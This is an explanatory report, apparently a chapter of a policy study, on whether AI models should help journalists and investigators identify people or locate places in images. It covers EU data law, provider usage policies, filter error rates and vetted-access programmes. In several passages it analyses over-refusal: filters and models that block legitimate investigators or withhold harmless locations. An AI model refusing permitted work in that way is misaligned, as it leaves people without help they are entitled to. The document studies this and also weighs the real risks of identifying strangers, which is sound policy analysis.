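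The naming tasks would use public figures and volunteers who had agreed to let strangers look for them. In some tasks, investigators should have to name a person from a single photo, and in others they should also be given forty candidates, as in a search through one military unit. The organisers would record whether investigators found the right answer in time, how long they took and how often they confidently gave a wrong one.

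A second group, with no training, would try to find addresses set up for the experiment, under the same three conditions. Without this group, the researchers would learn how much refusals hinder investigators but not whether the refusals protect anyone.

Detecting an increase in success from 50% to 65%, with the usual 80% chance of finding it if it exists, takes about 170 attempts per condition:

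7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 166

Fifty investigators doing about ten tasks each would supply roughly that number across the three conditions. The researchers would need somewhat more, because attempts by the same person or on the same photo aren't independent. If removing refusals raised success only from 62% to 65%, detecting the difference would take about 4,000 attempts per condition. An affordable experiment could therefore detect refusals that often keep investigators from an answer, but might miss those that do so only occasionally.

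## Separating requests by purpose

Refusals would hinder investigators much less if a model could distinguish their requests from a stalker's. Since 1995, European lawmakers have tried to draw a similar distinction by purpose, allowing journalists to handle personal data in ways that are illegal for other people. But judges usually apply that law years later, when they can examine the finished publication, while a model has to decide in seconds, often from one picture and one sentence.

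### How European law exempts journalism

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) restricts what organisations and individuals may do with information about an identifiable person. Article 85 requires each member state to reconcile this protection with freedom of expression and, where necessary, to exempt journalistic, academic, artistic and literary work from most of the regulation's chapters. The exemptions themselves are set in national law, so investigators have to check the law that applies to them.

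The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Buivids* (2019) under an earlier law with a similar exemption. The case concerned a Latvian man who filmed police officers while he gave a statement at their station. He put the video on YouTube, and Latvia's data protection agency told him to remove it because he hadn't told the officers what it was for. He said he wanted to expose unlawful conduct by the police.

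The judges held that the exemption could cover him even though he wasn't a professional journalist, and that he didn't have to prove any police misconduct. The exemption depended on whether his only aim was to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. They left that question to the Latvian court and told it to look for the answer in the video. The same reasoning could cover a volunteer who posts the coordinates of missile strikes under a pseudonym.

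The European Court of Human Rights' *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland* (2017) concerned the mass publication of personal tax data. Anyone in Finland can look up other people's taxable income at a tax office. In 2002 the newspaper Veropörssi printed the names and incomes of about 1.2 million people, roughly a third of the country's taxpayers. A sister company then started a service that let people text a name and get that person's tax details back. The Finnish authorities banned the service and publication on that scale, and the court found that the ban did not violate freedom of expression.

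The judges objected to the companies publishing the whole file with no analysis, but not to their collecting the data, since gathering information is an essential part of journalism. They inferred the purpose from the newspaper's layout, form and content, and the amount of data it disclosed. By analogy, a reporter who collects photos of everyone in a military unit to find one gunman is in a much stronger position than someone who publishes all the names and faces as a searchable list.

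Even with all this evidence, the newspaper's purpose was disputed. Finland's Data Protection Board and a Helsinki court had accepted that it was journalism before a higher court disagreed. A dissent from the judgment of the European Court of Human Rights (2017) called it arbitrary to judge journalism by the amount of information, its format and a supposed lack of public interest. The dissent has a point, because there is no set number of names at which an article becomes a directory.

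The Court of Justice of the European Union's *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* (2026) gives a fuller definition. The company sells online access to Swedish criminal judgments, and a man convicted in 2011 wanted the judgment against him removed. The company had an official certificate that protected its database as free expression, but the judges looked at what it did with the data. They held that journalistic work must aim to inform the public, follow the profession's ethical rules, and involve checking the facts and either editing the material or applying an editorial policy. Anyone could buy the judgments, including journalists who might find them useful. By the same reasoning, a face search engine open to every paying customer could hardly claim the exemption just because some of its customers are reporters.

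The definition also covers preparatory work, including information that journalists gather but decide not to use. A reporter who checks four possible matches and discards three may therefore be covered for all four checks.

The journalism exemption fits war-crimes documentation less well. A group that gives its files confidentially to prosecutors isn't trying to inform the public, and the judges held that states can't use Article 85 to create exemptions for purposes it doesn't list. The group would need another legal basis, such as the GDPR's separate provision for legal claims. A genocide scholar like Uğur Ümit Üngör might be able to use the academic exemption.

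### Faces and scraped databases

Under the GDPR, a photo of a face becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that can identify the person uniquely, as a face search engine does when it converts the face into a list of numbers. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but someone who posts a holiday photo probably hasn't made the numerical version of their face public.

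Article 9 has no exception for journalism, but it is in one of the chapters from which Article 85 lets member states exempt journalists. In *Legal Newsdesk*, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that the sensitivity of data affects whether an exemption is justified, but not whether a purpose is journalistic. A newsroom therefore needs a better reason to run a face search than to quote a public record.

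The EU's AI Act is stricter about the databases behind such searches. Since February 2025 it has prohibited selling or using AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The ban has no exception for journalism, and Article 85 of the GDPR allows exemptions only from the GDPR itself.

The ban covers only "untargeted" scraping, so investigators may still be able to collect some photos. Copying every face on a social network is clearly untargeted, while saving photos from the pages of one Syrian intelligence branch looks targeted. It is less clear whether the ban applies to a reporter who uploads one photo to a search engine built by scraping. She didn't build the database, but her upload may expand it if the service keeps the picture.

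### Anthropic's exemption for journalism

Anthropic's current rules also depend on purpose. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes that took effect on 12 November clarify existing rules, and they draw on surveillance misuse the company has seen. The policy bans unmasking anonymous people only when the intent is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them, so a reporter who exposes the officials behind a network of fake accounts can argue that the ban doesn't apply to her.

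The ban on tracking, which includes facial recognition, has no such condition. It applies even to analyzing data collected earlier, so a reporter does need an exemption here. Anthropic ends that section by allowing journalism, "provided these activities are not used for the purposes prohibited above".

That condition makes more sense read generously, as a ban on using facial recognition to track people rather than a ban on all facial recognition. A journalist could then compare a gunman's face with a photo of a named soldier, but couldn't use faces to follow a private person around a city. A literal reading would cancel the exemption, because facial recognition is prohibited above and journalism that uses it wouldn't be exempt. The exemption would then cover only what was already allowed, and there would have been little reason to mention journalism.

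Reporters still can't safely rely on the exemption because it applies only to the section on surveillance. Anthropic's separate privacy section forbids collecting private information without permission and has no exemption for journalism. Its examples include biometric data and facial recognition. A soldier's face in a published video may not count as private information, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

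Press coverage has made the permission sound broader than it is. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* lists journalism among the activities that "remain permitted" but leaves out the condition. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the same revision took journalism off the list of high-risk uses. For uses on that list, a qualified person must review the output, and the people affected must know that AI was involved. The change spares reporters those duties but doesn't settle whether they may compare faces.

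Anthropic could settle this with one sentence saying either that journalists may not use Claude for facial recognition, or that they may use it to compare a face with a short list of candidates to verify footage.

### A purpose costs nothing to invent

A man looking for his former wife can claim to be a reporter verifying footage, and the model can't check whether he is. If the claim gets him an answer, other people like him will learn to make it. Suppose 2% of all requests are harmful, and users say they are journalists in half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. Then 2% of the requests from self-described journalists are harmful too, so the claim doesn't help the model tell which requests are harmful.

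One reply is that a false statement shifts responsibility to the person who makes it. Finland's tax administration applies this idea by requiring anyone who orders digital tax data for journalism to tick one box declaring that purpose and another promising not to publish the data as a list. When the companies behind Veropörssi ordered data, officials asked for more information about their purpose. The companies cancelled the order and paid people to copy the records by hand at local tax offices. The questions slowed the companies but didn't stop them, and the European Court of Human Rights later held it against them that they had avoided the usual ordering process.

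That worked because the companies had a name and an address. Someone with a free chatbot account may have given neither, and usually risks losing only the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, for all kinds of violations. It forbids banned users from opening new ones, but a determined stalker may try anyway. Shifting the blame to him also doesn't help the woman he has found.

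The rest of the conversation is better evidence of purpose. Someone checking a video of an airstrike may ask for other possible locations or a more recent satellite picture. Someone who asks where a photo was taken and then when the woman in it usually gets home is much more likely to intend harm. Suppose questions about a person's daily routine appear in 20% of harmful conversations and 0.2% of legitimate ones. In 100,000 conversations, 2% of them harmful, such questions would appear in 400 harmful conversations and 196 legitimate ones, so a conversation that includes one has a 67% chance of being harmful.

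The absence of such a question is only weak evidence that a request is harmless, since the harmful share among the remaining conversations falls only from 2% to 1.6%. A careful stalker will keep quiet about his aims or split the job into innocent-looking pieces, as the Iranian malware developer did. An honest reporter may also say little, because she is protecting a source or doesn't want to describe an unpublished story to a technology company.

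A provider can learn more about a request's purpose from the kind of output requested than from the reason given, much as the judges learned more from the layout of Veropörssi than from the companies' arguments. Finding the building that a missile hit is a normal part of an investigation. Regular updates on a private person's location are useful mainly for following her, and a provider can refuse to supply them without deciding whether the user is lying. But many requests call for the same output whatever their purpose. For example, the name of the street below a balcony can help an investigator verify a video of an airstrike, or help a violent man find the home of someone he wants to hurt.

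### What a filter would get wrong

Suppose a provider builds a filter that judges purpose from all this evidence. Of 100,000 requests to locate a photo or name a person, 2% are harmful. The filter catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It therefore stops 1,800 harmful requests and 4,900 legitimate ones, and the share of blocks that are errors is

4,900 / (4,900 + 1,800) ≈ 73%

Most blocks are errors because only one request in 50 is harmful. If only one in 1,000 were harmful, about 98% of blocks would be errors.

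The filter can still be worth having even though it blocks about 2.7 legitimate requests for every harmful one. If it keeps a violent man from finding someone and stops three tourists from learning the name of a beach, it clearly does more good than harm. The case for it is weaker when the people blocked are investigators, and a filter like this would probably block them far more often than tourists.

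An investigator's requests can look very much like a stalker's. Investigators ask repeatedly about the same person, without that person's consent, and use old photos and friends' posts. The Tadamon investigation used a fake Facebook profile, and without context it would have looked like stalking.

Suppose, then, that 1,000 of the legitimate requests come from investigators and the filter wrongly blocks 40% of them.

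| Source of request | Requests | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with harmful aims | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% |
| Investigators | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 97,000 | 4,500 | 4.6% |

Overall, the filter still blocks 5% of legitimate requests, and 73% of its blocks are still errors. The provider would discover the problem only by measuring the filter's errors on investigators' requests separately, perhaps with old requests that newsrooms had agreed to share.

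Letting through anyone who claims to be a journalist would give all 400 blocked investigators their answers. It would also let through 900 of the 1,800 blocked people with harmful aims if half of them learned to make the same claim.

A stated purpose is therefore much better evidence that a request is harmful than that it is legitimate. People rarely claim a harmful purpose falsely, so if a man says he wants to find the woman who left him, a model can refuse on that statement alone. A model shouldn't identify a stranger from her face just because the user claims to be a journalist, since the answer is too dangerous if the claim is false. To locate the site of a missile strike, a model seldom needs to know the user's purpose.

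Providers can rely more on purpose when they have time to investigate. If an automatic system suspends a reporter's account for tracking a general, she can appeal and show the article she published. The reviewer can then judge her purpose from her work, as a court would. A model deciding whether to answer her first question has no article to look at, but it may be able to see that the man in the photo is a general.

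## Separating requests by who is in the image

A provider could let the model decide how much to reveal based on the image, which the model can examine even though it can't verify who a user is or why they are asking. For example, requests about a general at a press conference and a girl in her bedroom should get different answers, whoever is asking.

### Contextual integrity

Researchers usually support this approach by citing the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, which she named in 2004. In her view, whether information may properly be shared depends on the norms of the setting it came from, not simply on whether it is private or public. If a patient tells her doctor that she is pregnant, the doctor may tell a nurse, but telling the patient's employer would break the norms of medicine.

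A flow has five parts: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, the condition under which the information is shared, such as confidentiality. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes et al., 2026) applies this to photos. The subject is anyone in the picture, the sender is whoever posted it, the recipient is the model's user, and the information is the location at some level of detail. A tourist posing in front of the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas presumably wants people to know where she is. A woman who posts a picture of her cat hasn't told anyone which street is visible through the window, so a model that names the street creates a flow she didn't start.

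The same reasoning applies to faces. Everyone on the street can see a protester's face, and her colleagues know her name, but strangers normally can't connect the two. A face search engine lets them make that connection, and her being in public doesn't settle whether they should. The theory can also support naming someone. Where police officers are expected to show a name or number when they arrest people, an officer who hides both is the one breaking the norm.

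Some norms are bad, however. Soldiers may have a firm norm against naming one another to outsiders, and nobody should respect it after a massacre. Nissenbaum sensibly allows other moral and political values to override existing norms, but this means her theory alone isn't enough to decide the hardest cases.

### From ministers to bystanders

The case for naming people in images is strongest for senior officials at work. They hold public power, their faces are already familiar, and a reverse image search will usually identify them anyway. The main objections are that the model may name a lookalike and that even a minister has a private life. Naming a minister in a photo of him leaving a clinic, for example, reveals something about his health.

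Police officers and soldiers also use the state's power, sometimes to kill, and it is hard to sue or prosecute them without knowing their names. But most of them aren't public figures, many are junior, and angry strangers may go to their homes if they are named. Captured soldiers need more protection, because the Geneva Conventions shield prisoners of war from public curiosity.

When a video shows a crime, naming a person in it may be the only way to start a case. It may also ruin someone who was only standing nearby, as nearly happened to the two spectators in Boston. Giving the name to the police does less damage than publishing it, but a model can't control which its user will do.

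Naming peaceful protesters rarely holds anyone to account, and it can help a government jail them. But some people at protests commit crimes. After the attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021, volunteers identified many rioters for the FBI. A rule that protected only peaceful protesters would require the model to judge from a still image who had been peaceful.

Naming the dead has value as evidence and can end a family's search, but the family may also learn of the death from a stranger's post. Survivors, especially of sexual violence, should usually decide for themselves whether to be named. There is even less reason to name witnesses publicly, because a court can test their evidence without releasing their names.

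A general-purpose model should almost never name a child from a photo. The most justifiable exceptions involve missing children. Investigators looking for Ukrainian children taken to Russia have compared family photos with pictures on Russian adoption websites. They already had the children's names, so they needed to compare photos rather than search for a name.

When an image shows a private setting, the setting matters more than the rank of the person in it. Withholding a bedroom's location is a good default, but it is the wrong choice when someone is holding a victim there. Europol, the European Union's police agency, publishes objects cropped from the backgrounds of child abuse images and asks the public where they come from. This lets people help without seeing the victims, and investigators could often crop images the same way before giving them to a model.

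### Masked immigration agents

The masked agents who carried out immigration arrests in the United States in 2025 and 2026 are harder to classify. They were using state power in public, sometimes in plain clothes, but the government said that naming them would endanger them.

People have tried to name masked agents in different ways. Reporters identified Jonathan Ross from politicians' remarks and a court filing. Volunteers for ICE List, a website run from the Netherlands, used AI to fill in the covered parts of agents' faces, then ran the results through face search engines. That method can misidentify a stranger who resembles the generated face, as happened in Minneapolis. In Los Angeles, three women were accused of livestreaming as they followed an agent home and then posting the agent's address on Instagram, according to The Independent's *Judge blocks California's ban on federal agents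 wearing masks*.

Federal law makes it a crime to publish a federal officer's home address or phone number in order to threaten them, but that law doesn't cover names. In June 2025, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill to punish people who publish a federal officer's name with the intent to obstruct an investigation or an immigration operation. 92Q's *Federal Judge Blocks California's Mask Ban Targeting ICE Agents* reports that Democratic leaders in Congress, by contrast, demanded a ban on face coverings for immigration agents in February 2026. The Week's *Judge rejects California's ICE mask ban, OKs ID law* describes masks as a central question in that month's talks on funding the Department of Homeland Security.

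Several states passed laws of their own, and federal courts stopped them from applying to federal agents.

| Law | What it required | Outcome for federal agents |
|---|---|---|
| California, No Secret Police Act | No face coverings on duty, with exceptions | A judge blocked it in February 2026 because it exempted state officers |
| California, No Vigilantes Act | Visible identification for officers out of uniform | The Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled against it in October 2026 |
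| New York, enacted May 2026 | No masks, and visible identification | A judge blocked it provisionally in August 2026 |
| Virginia, passed spring 2026 | No face coverings, and visible identification | The Fourth Circuit appeals court ruled against it in November 2026 |

More than a dozen other states had pursued similar laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California's 'No Vigilantes Act' requiring ID from immigration agents blocked* (2026). *Federal judge blocks New York's ban on ICE agents wearing masks* (Vielkind, 2026) reports the New York ruling, which also covered identification, according to ABC News' *Judge rules New York can't ban federal agents from wearing face coverings* (2026).

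The appeals courts decided whether a state may give orders to the federal government, not whether the public should know who the agents are. Jefferson Public Radio's *California's ban on masked immigration agents struck down by federal appeals court* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, in an earlier ruling in April, declined to weigh California's public safety concerns. The Fourth Circuit said it did not doubt that Virginia's objections to masks were sincere and reasonable, according to Police1's *Federal appeals court rules against Va. law prohibiting face coverings*. A provider therefore can't use these rulings to justify either naming an agent or refusing to.

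The government defends masks on safety grounds. In the California case, its lawyer cited Homeland Security claims that assaults and threats against agents had increased several times over. *Court Slaps Down Virginia's ICE Mask Ban* (Charles, 2026) reports that the Justice Department also raised threats to agents' families in the Virginia case. California's lawyer replied that no concrete evidence showed that agents needed masks to do their jobs. She also cited US citizens who had thought that the agents detaining them were kidnappers. The judge, Christina Snyder, repeatedly asked why a ban would impede agents who had rarely worn masks before 2025, and she found that they could work without them. Her finding doesn't rule out the risk to agents' families, because threats can be real even if the job doesn't require masks.

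California's identification law required officers to show their agency and either a name or a badge number, according to Uno TV's *California pierde en corte*. That was a sensible compromise, because a number lets a court or the agency trace an officer without telling everyone online whom to look for. But the compromise works only if the agency cooperates, and the Department of Homeland Security wouldn't confirm Ross's name even after the shooting. When the government won't identify an agent who has killed someone, journalists have a strong reason to do it themselves. They have much less reason to name every agent who stood at a door during a raid, and no reason to publish where any agent lives.

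### Letting the picture set the level of detail

A model can answer a location request with a less precise location instead of giving an address or refusing. In *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024) built an early system for doing this. An administrator or the image's owner chose one of five levels to protect: country, city, neighbourhood, named place or coordinates. A second model then blocked any reply that revealed that level or anything finer. With protection set at the city, the system would allow a reply that placed a food truck in the United States but block one that used the 504 area code on the truck's menu to place it in New Orleans.

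To test this, annotators held conversations with GPT-4V about 1,000 stock photos chosen to resemble social media posts, and labelled what each of its 4,072 replies revealed. The researchers scored the blocking models by F1, which combines the share of their blocks that were right with the share of necessary blocks they made, and has a maximum of 1. The best models scored about 0.8 for countries, cities and neighbourhoods. Blocking the names of restaurants and buildings was harder, and models trained for the task did better at it than GPT-4V. When GPT-4V was supposed to reveal only the country, it still let through enough detail for a mapping service to place 3% of the photos within 20 kilometres of where they were taken.

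This system needs someone to set the level. A social network could ask the person who posts a photo to set it, but a chatbot usually can't tell who owns a downloaded picture. The owner's wishes may also be the wrong guide, since the owner of an execution video may be one of the killers.

Yang and colleagues left out the owner and asked models to infer from the picture how much location detail to give. They collected 1,200 photos, most of them from Flickr, and had people label each one by whether a model should abstain, name the country or city, or give the exact location. After training, the annotators agreed fairly well, but the researchers had to settle disagreements on 39 of 200 photos that two people had labelled. They then tested 14 models. The table shows some results for a simple question about where a photo was taken.

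| Model | Right level | Too precise | Not precise enough | Answered when it should have abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.5% | 29.5% | 22.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 83.5% |

About 40% of the photos were labeled for abstention, so a model that refused every request would have scored about 40%, not far below the best model tested. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 had similar accuracy, but GPT-5 mostly revealed too much, while Claude mostly withheld locations that the annotators thought were harmless to share. Showing GPT-5 three similar photos with their labels reduced its over-precise answers by 24.9%.

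The labels are a problem for investigators. The annotation guidelines default to abstention for homes, children, unlawful acts and politically sensitive events, with exceptions for public places and posed photos but not for exposing a crime. A model that located the Cameroonian execution video could have lost points for a correct answer, because the video shows a crime and two small children. In another example, the researchers think a model should refuse to give the location of a protest outside Ukraine's parliament. The building is easy to find, and naming it does far less harm than naming the people in front of it.

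Yang and colleagues also assume that the user could be anyone, including someone malicious, which is realistic for a public chatbot. But the recipient is one of the five parts of Nissenbaum's theory, and the part that distinguishes a war-crimes prosecutor from the secret police. Under a rule based only on the image, a model has to give both the same answer.

In October 2026, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, tried to move models towards the right level without retraining them. Before a model produces its first word, it has converted the picture and question into long lists of numbers called hidden states. The researchers averaged the hidden states for photos at each of the three levels and found a direction, *a*, that runs roughly from "exact location" through "city" to "abstain". For a new photo with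 hidden state *h*, they calculated

*u* = (*h* − *h̄*) · *a*

where *h̄* is the average over all the example photos. Two cut-off points turn *u* into a level. With invented cut-offs of −0.3 and 0.4, a score of 0.7 would mean abstaining, 0.1 would mean naming the country or city, and −0.8 would mean giving the exact place. While the model writes its answer, the software then adds numbers to the hidden states that make it more reticent or more specific. It leaves the model alone at the middle level.

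On 243 test photos, steering raised average accuracy across four small open models from about 40%, no better than refusing everything, to 55%. Choosing the level from hidden-state scores was correct 61.5% of the time, compared with 44.9% when the researchers asked the models to choose. Even when the researchers supplied the correct level, the answers matched it only 65% to 74% of the time.

The method did worse on the photos that Luo and colleagues had taken in California. It raised the accuracy of all four models, but only to between 30% and 44%. A model that refused every request would have scored 64%, because most of those photos called for abstention, but it would also have withheld every harmless location. The idea is promising, but a provider that used it now would often reveal someone's home or refuse to locate a monument.

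People can also make a photo harder to locate before they post it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that misleads models with changes meant to be invisible to people. In the paper's tests, models placed fewer than 5% of the altered photos within a kilometre of where they were taken. An investigator could still match such a photo by eye. But the system can also replace revealing objects with invented ones. A witness who used that option on footage of an attack might protect her home but also make her evidence look forged.

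### Recognising someone before deciding whether to name them

A rule such as "name only public figures" is circular when a model has only a face to work from. The model must recognise the person to find out whether they are a public figure, and the rule is meant to limit that recognition. A rule about settings avoids this problem, because a model can tell that a photo shows a bedroom without knowing whose it is.

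A provider can let the model recognise everyone but withhold most of the names from ordinary users. The provider may still be processing faces in a way that European law restricts. Refusals can also reveal information. If a model named everyone except protected witnesses, a user could infer from its refusal to name a woman that she was one. A provider also cannot treat everyone the model recognises as a public figure, because the victim of a famous crime may appear in thousands of captioned photos without having sought any public role.

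Captions and name tapes avoid the problem, since the model only has to read them. It should attribute the name to the caption, because captions can be false. Uniforms and settings can show that someone is acting officially without revealing who he is, so a model can help identify his unit or rank. But there is no uniform to go by when a masked agent makes an arrest in jeans.

Another option is software that compares each face only with a closed list of perhaps 5,000 approved public figures. At the earlier rate of one false match per million comparisons, it would wrongly match about one in 200 people who aren't on the list. If half of 1,000 photos show someone on the list and the software finds 90% of them, it gives 450 right names and two or three wrong ones. If only ten of the photos show someone on the list, it gives nine right names and about five wrong ones. War footage is closer to the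 second case, because almost nobody in it is famous.

Someone also has to maintain the list of public figures, and governments would have reasons to ask for removals. Even a well-run list would leave out most of the people investigators need to name. In the cases described earlier, they were looking for a sergeant in Cameroon, a Syrian intelligence officer and an immigration agent in Minneapolis, none of whom was a public figure before the killings. A public-figure rule would stop a model from identifying the soldier who fired but let it identify the president who commands the army, whom reporters can already recognise.

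A one-to-one comparison avoids the circularity because the investigator already has a name and the model doesn't have to recognise anyone. But the police can also use it against protesters.

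## Vetted access programmes that already exist

A picture can't show whether the person asking about it is a reporter or a secret policeman. Under vetted access, a provider checks who people are and what they do before letting them use a restricted tool. AI companies have gone furthest with this in cybersecurity, which has a similar problem because code that proves a hospital's network is vulnerable also helps a criminal break into it. Other programmes give academics social media data, and the makers of some identification tools simply choose their customers.

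### Cybersecurity

Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of a product suite called Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was trying to reach many more defenders through verification. Anthropic has since widened access, and individual researchers on a paid plan can apply to use newer Mythos models with fewer restrictions, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

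| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Anyone with a paid plan for Defense Access; only organisations for Red Team and Specialized Access | Adults and organisations for Blue; only organisations for Red |
| What the company checks | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, security controls, and evidence of past work for Red Team Access | Government ID, details of the organisation, intended use, and account security |
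| What approval unlocks | Malware analysis (Defense), writing exploits (Red Team), testing systems such as power grids (Specialized) | Fewer refusals for defensive work (Blue); advanced testing and specialised models (Red) |
| What the company keeps | Usage data, with exemptions for some organisations | Usage data, unless the customer has a separate agreement |
| How access ends | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at any time if it sees violations | OpenAI may suspend or end it at its sole discretion, without a refund |

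An individual applying to Anthropic needs a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, for similar checks. Since September, OpenAI has also required individuals to log in with a hardware security key, and anyone without one goes back to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The key makes a vetted account harder to take over.

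With these checks, a user who misuses the tool risks more than losing an account. A stalker would be more cautious about posing as a reporter if the company had a copy of his passport, though an ID check can't show what he wants the tool for.

Anthropic checks purpose more thoroughly for Red Team Access. A firm that tests other companies' security needs one proof that Anthropic can look up, such as an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without one must instead show that it registered as a business at least a year ago, describes its services publicly and employs at least two certified testers. It must also provide a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A criminal could fake some of this evidence, but that would take far more work than falsely claiming to be a security researcher.

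Security testers can also show that they have permission. A bank can authorise someone to attack its network, and both companies require such authorisation for work on other people's systems. Investigators can't get equivalent permission from the people they are trying to identify. Amjad Yousef, for example, would never have agreed to be identified as the gunman in Tadamon. A programme for investigators would therefore need a different way to judge purpose.

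### What approval changes

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many advanced requests, such as bypassing a login, the company's models completed at different access tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

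The first two figures are so close because Blue removes separate filters that screen requests, but the model itself still refuses most of this work. OpenAI chose advanced requests for the test, so Blue may help more with ordinary defence. A completed request also isn't necessarily a correct answer. Identification could present the same problem, because OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse to name people. If its current models are trained the same way, switching off a filter for a vetted newsroom might achieve very little, and the company might have to train a separate model for a much smaller group of customers.

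Blue also makes no difference on some of OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI applies standard safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra unless the customer has Red, and individuals can't currently apply for Red. A freelance researcher can therefore pass every check and still get the same refusals from that model as an unvetted user.

Anthropic's programme relaxes safeguards but leaves the company's usage policy in force. This works in cybersecurity because the policy already permits testing with the system owner's authorisation. It would work less well for identifying faces, because Anthropic's exemption for journalism is unclear. Until Anthropic clarifies it, a programme that only reduced refusals could give a reporter an answer she wasn't allowed to use.

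### Delays, records and liability

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days and keep using the ordinary models in the meantime. A newsroom can manage these waits only if it applies before it needs the tool, rather than on the morning of a missile strike.

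Applicants can also get stuck. One user's unverified post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, describes passing the identity check and then being told that the account might be ineligible. Support staff reportedly said they could not escalate the case. The user says Anthropic's programme verified them instantly. How often this happens is unclear from one complaint, but the case shows why a working appeal matters.

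In October, Anthropic listed reasons why it might not admit an organisation. It takes more care with applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over access. These are sensible precautions against building a tool for secret police. But if applied to investigators, they could count against a non-profit that prepares files for war-crimes prosecutors. They could also exclude a reporter living under a government that might seize her laptop, while admitting her exiled colleagues in Berlin.

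Anthropic requires data retention to monitor misuse. The retained data may reveal weaknesses in a security team's software, or could identify an investigator's suspects and the witnesses who filmed them. Anthropic is introducing a system that lets eligible business customers store this data in cloud infrastructure they control. By default, the customer's own staff would do any human review, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. A large newsroom might be able to use a similar system, but a volunteer probably couldn't.

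OpenAI's terms also move legal risk to the customer. Customers must cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over a use that broke the programme's terms, unless they are government bodies that can't legally agree to do so. OpenAI also removes the usual limits on these customers' liability. A bank can insure itself against such a claim, but a small human-rights group that named the wrong man might have to close.

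### Biology, and the lack of a programme for investigators

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research. The company runs it in partnership with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September 2026. It was then offering the model only to a set of American organisations but planned to admit more.

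Admission to OpenAI's biology programmes depends heavily on the applicant's employer. *Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. A scientist at a well-known university can meet these conditions much more easily than an equally capable scientist working alone.

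Neither company appears to offer an equivalent for journalists or human-rights investigators. Anthropic names only the cybersecurity and life-science programmes in its usage policy, though it allows for others. Non-profits can join the cybersecurity programme, so a group like Amnesty might get help analysing spyware on its own devices, but approval wouldn't get it any more help identifying a person in a video.

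The closest existing programme for the press offers a tool that checks a text for an invisible watermark to estimate whether Claude helped write it. Anthropic makes it available, as EU law requires, to media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups in the European Union, among others. The tool can't locate photos, but it shows that a provider can open a programme to newsrooms and non-profits. Admitting the wrong person does little harm because they can only check texts, whereas the same mistake in a programme for identifying strangers could be much more dangerous.

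Anthropic may also agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it considers the contract and safeguards adequate. In principle, a ministry could negotiate changes to a rule that a newspaper has to accept as written.

### Platform data for researchers

Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers can ask a national regulator to obtain non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The regulator, rather than the company, decides whether to grant access. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

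Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. They must also need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or what platforms do about those risks. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously compromise security or confidential information. The regulator can end access for a researcher who no longer meets the conditions, but must first give them a chance to respond, which OpenAI's terms for its cybersecurity programme don't guarantee.

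Most newspapers don't qualify because scientific research isn't their main purpose. A civil society group may qualify if it does scientific research as part of a public-interest mission. The topic can also be an obstacle. The execution video from Cameroon, for example, was very important evidence but had little to do with risks in the EU.

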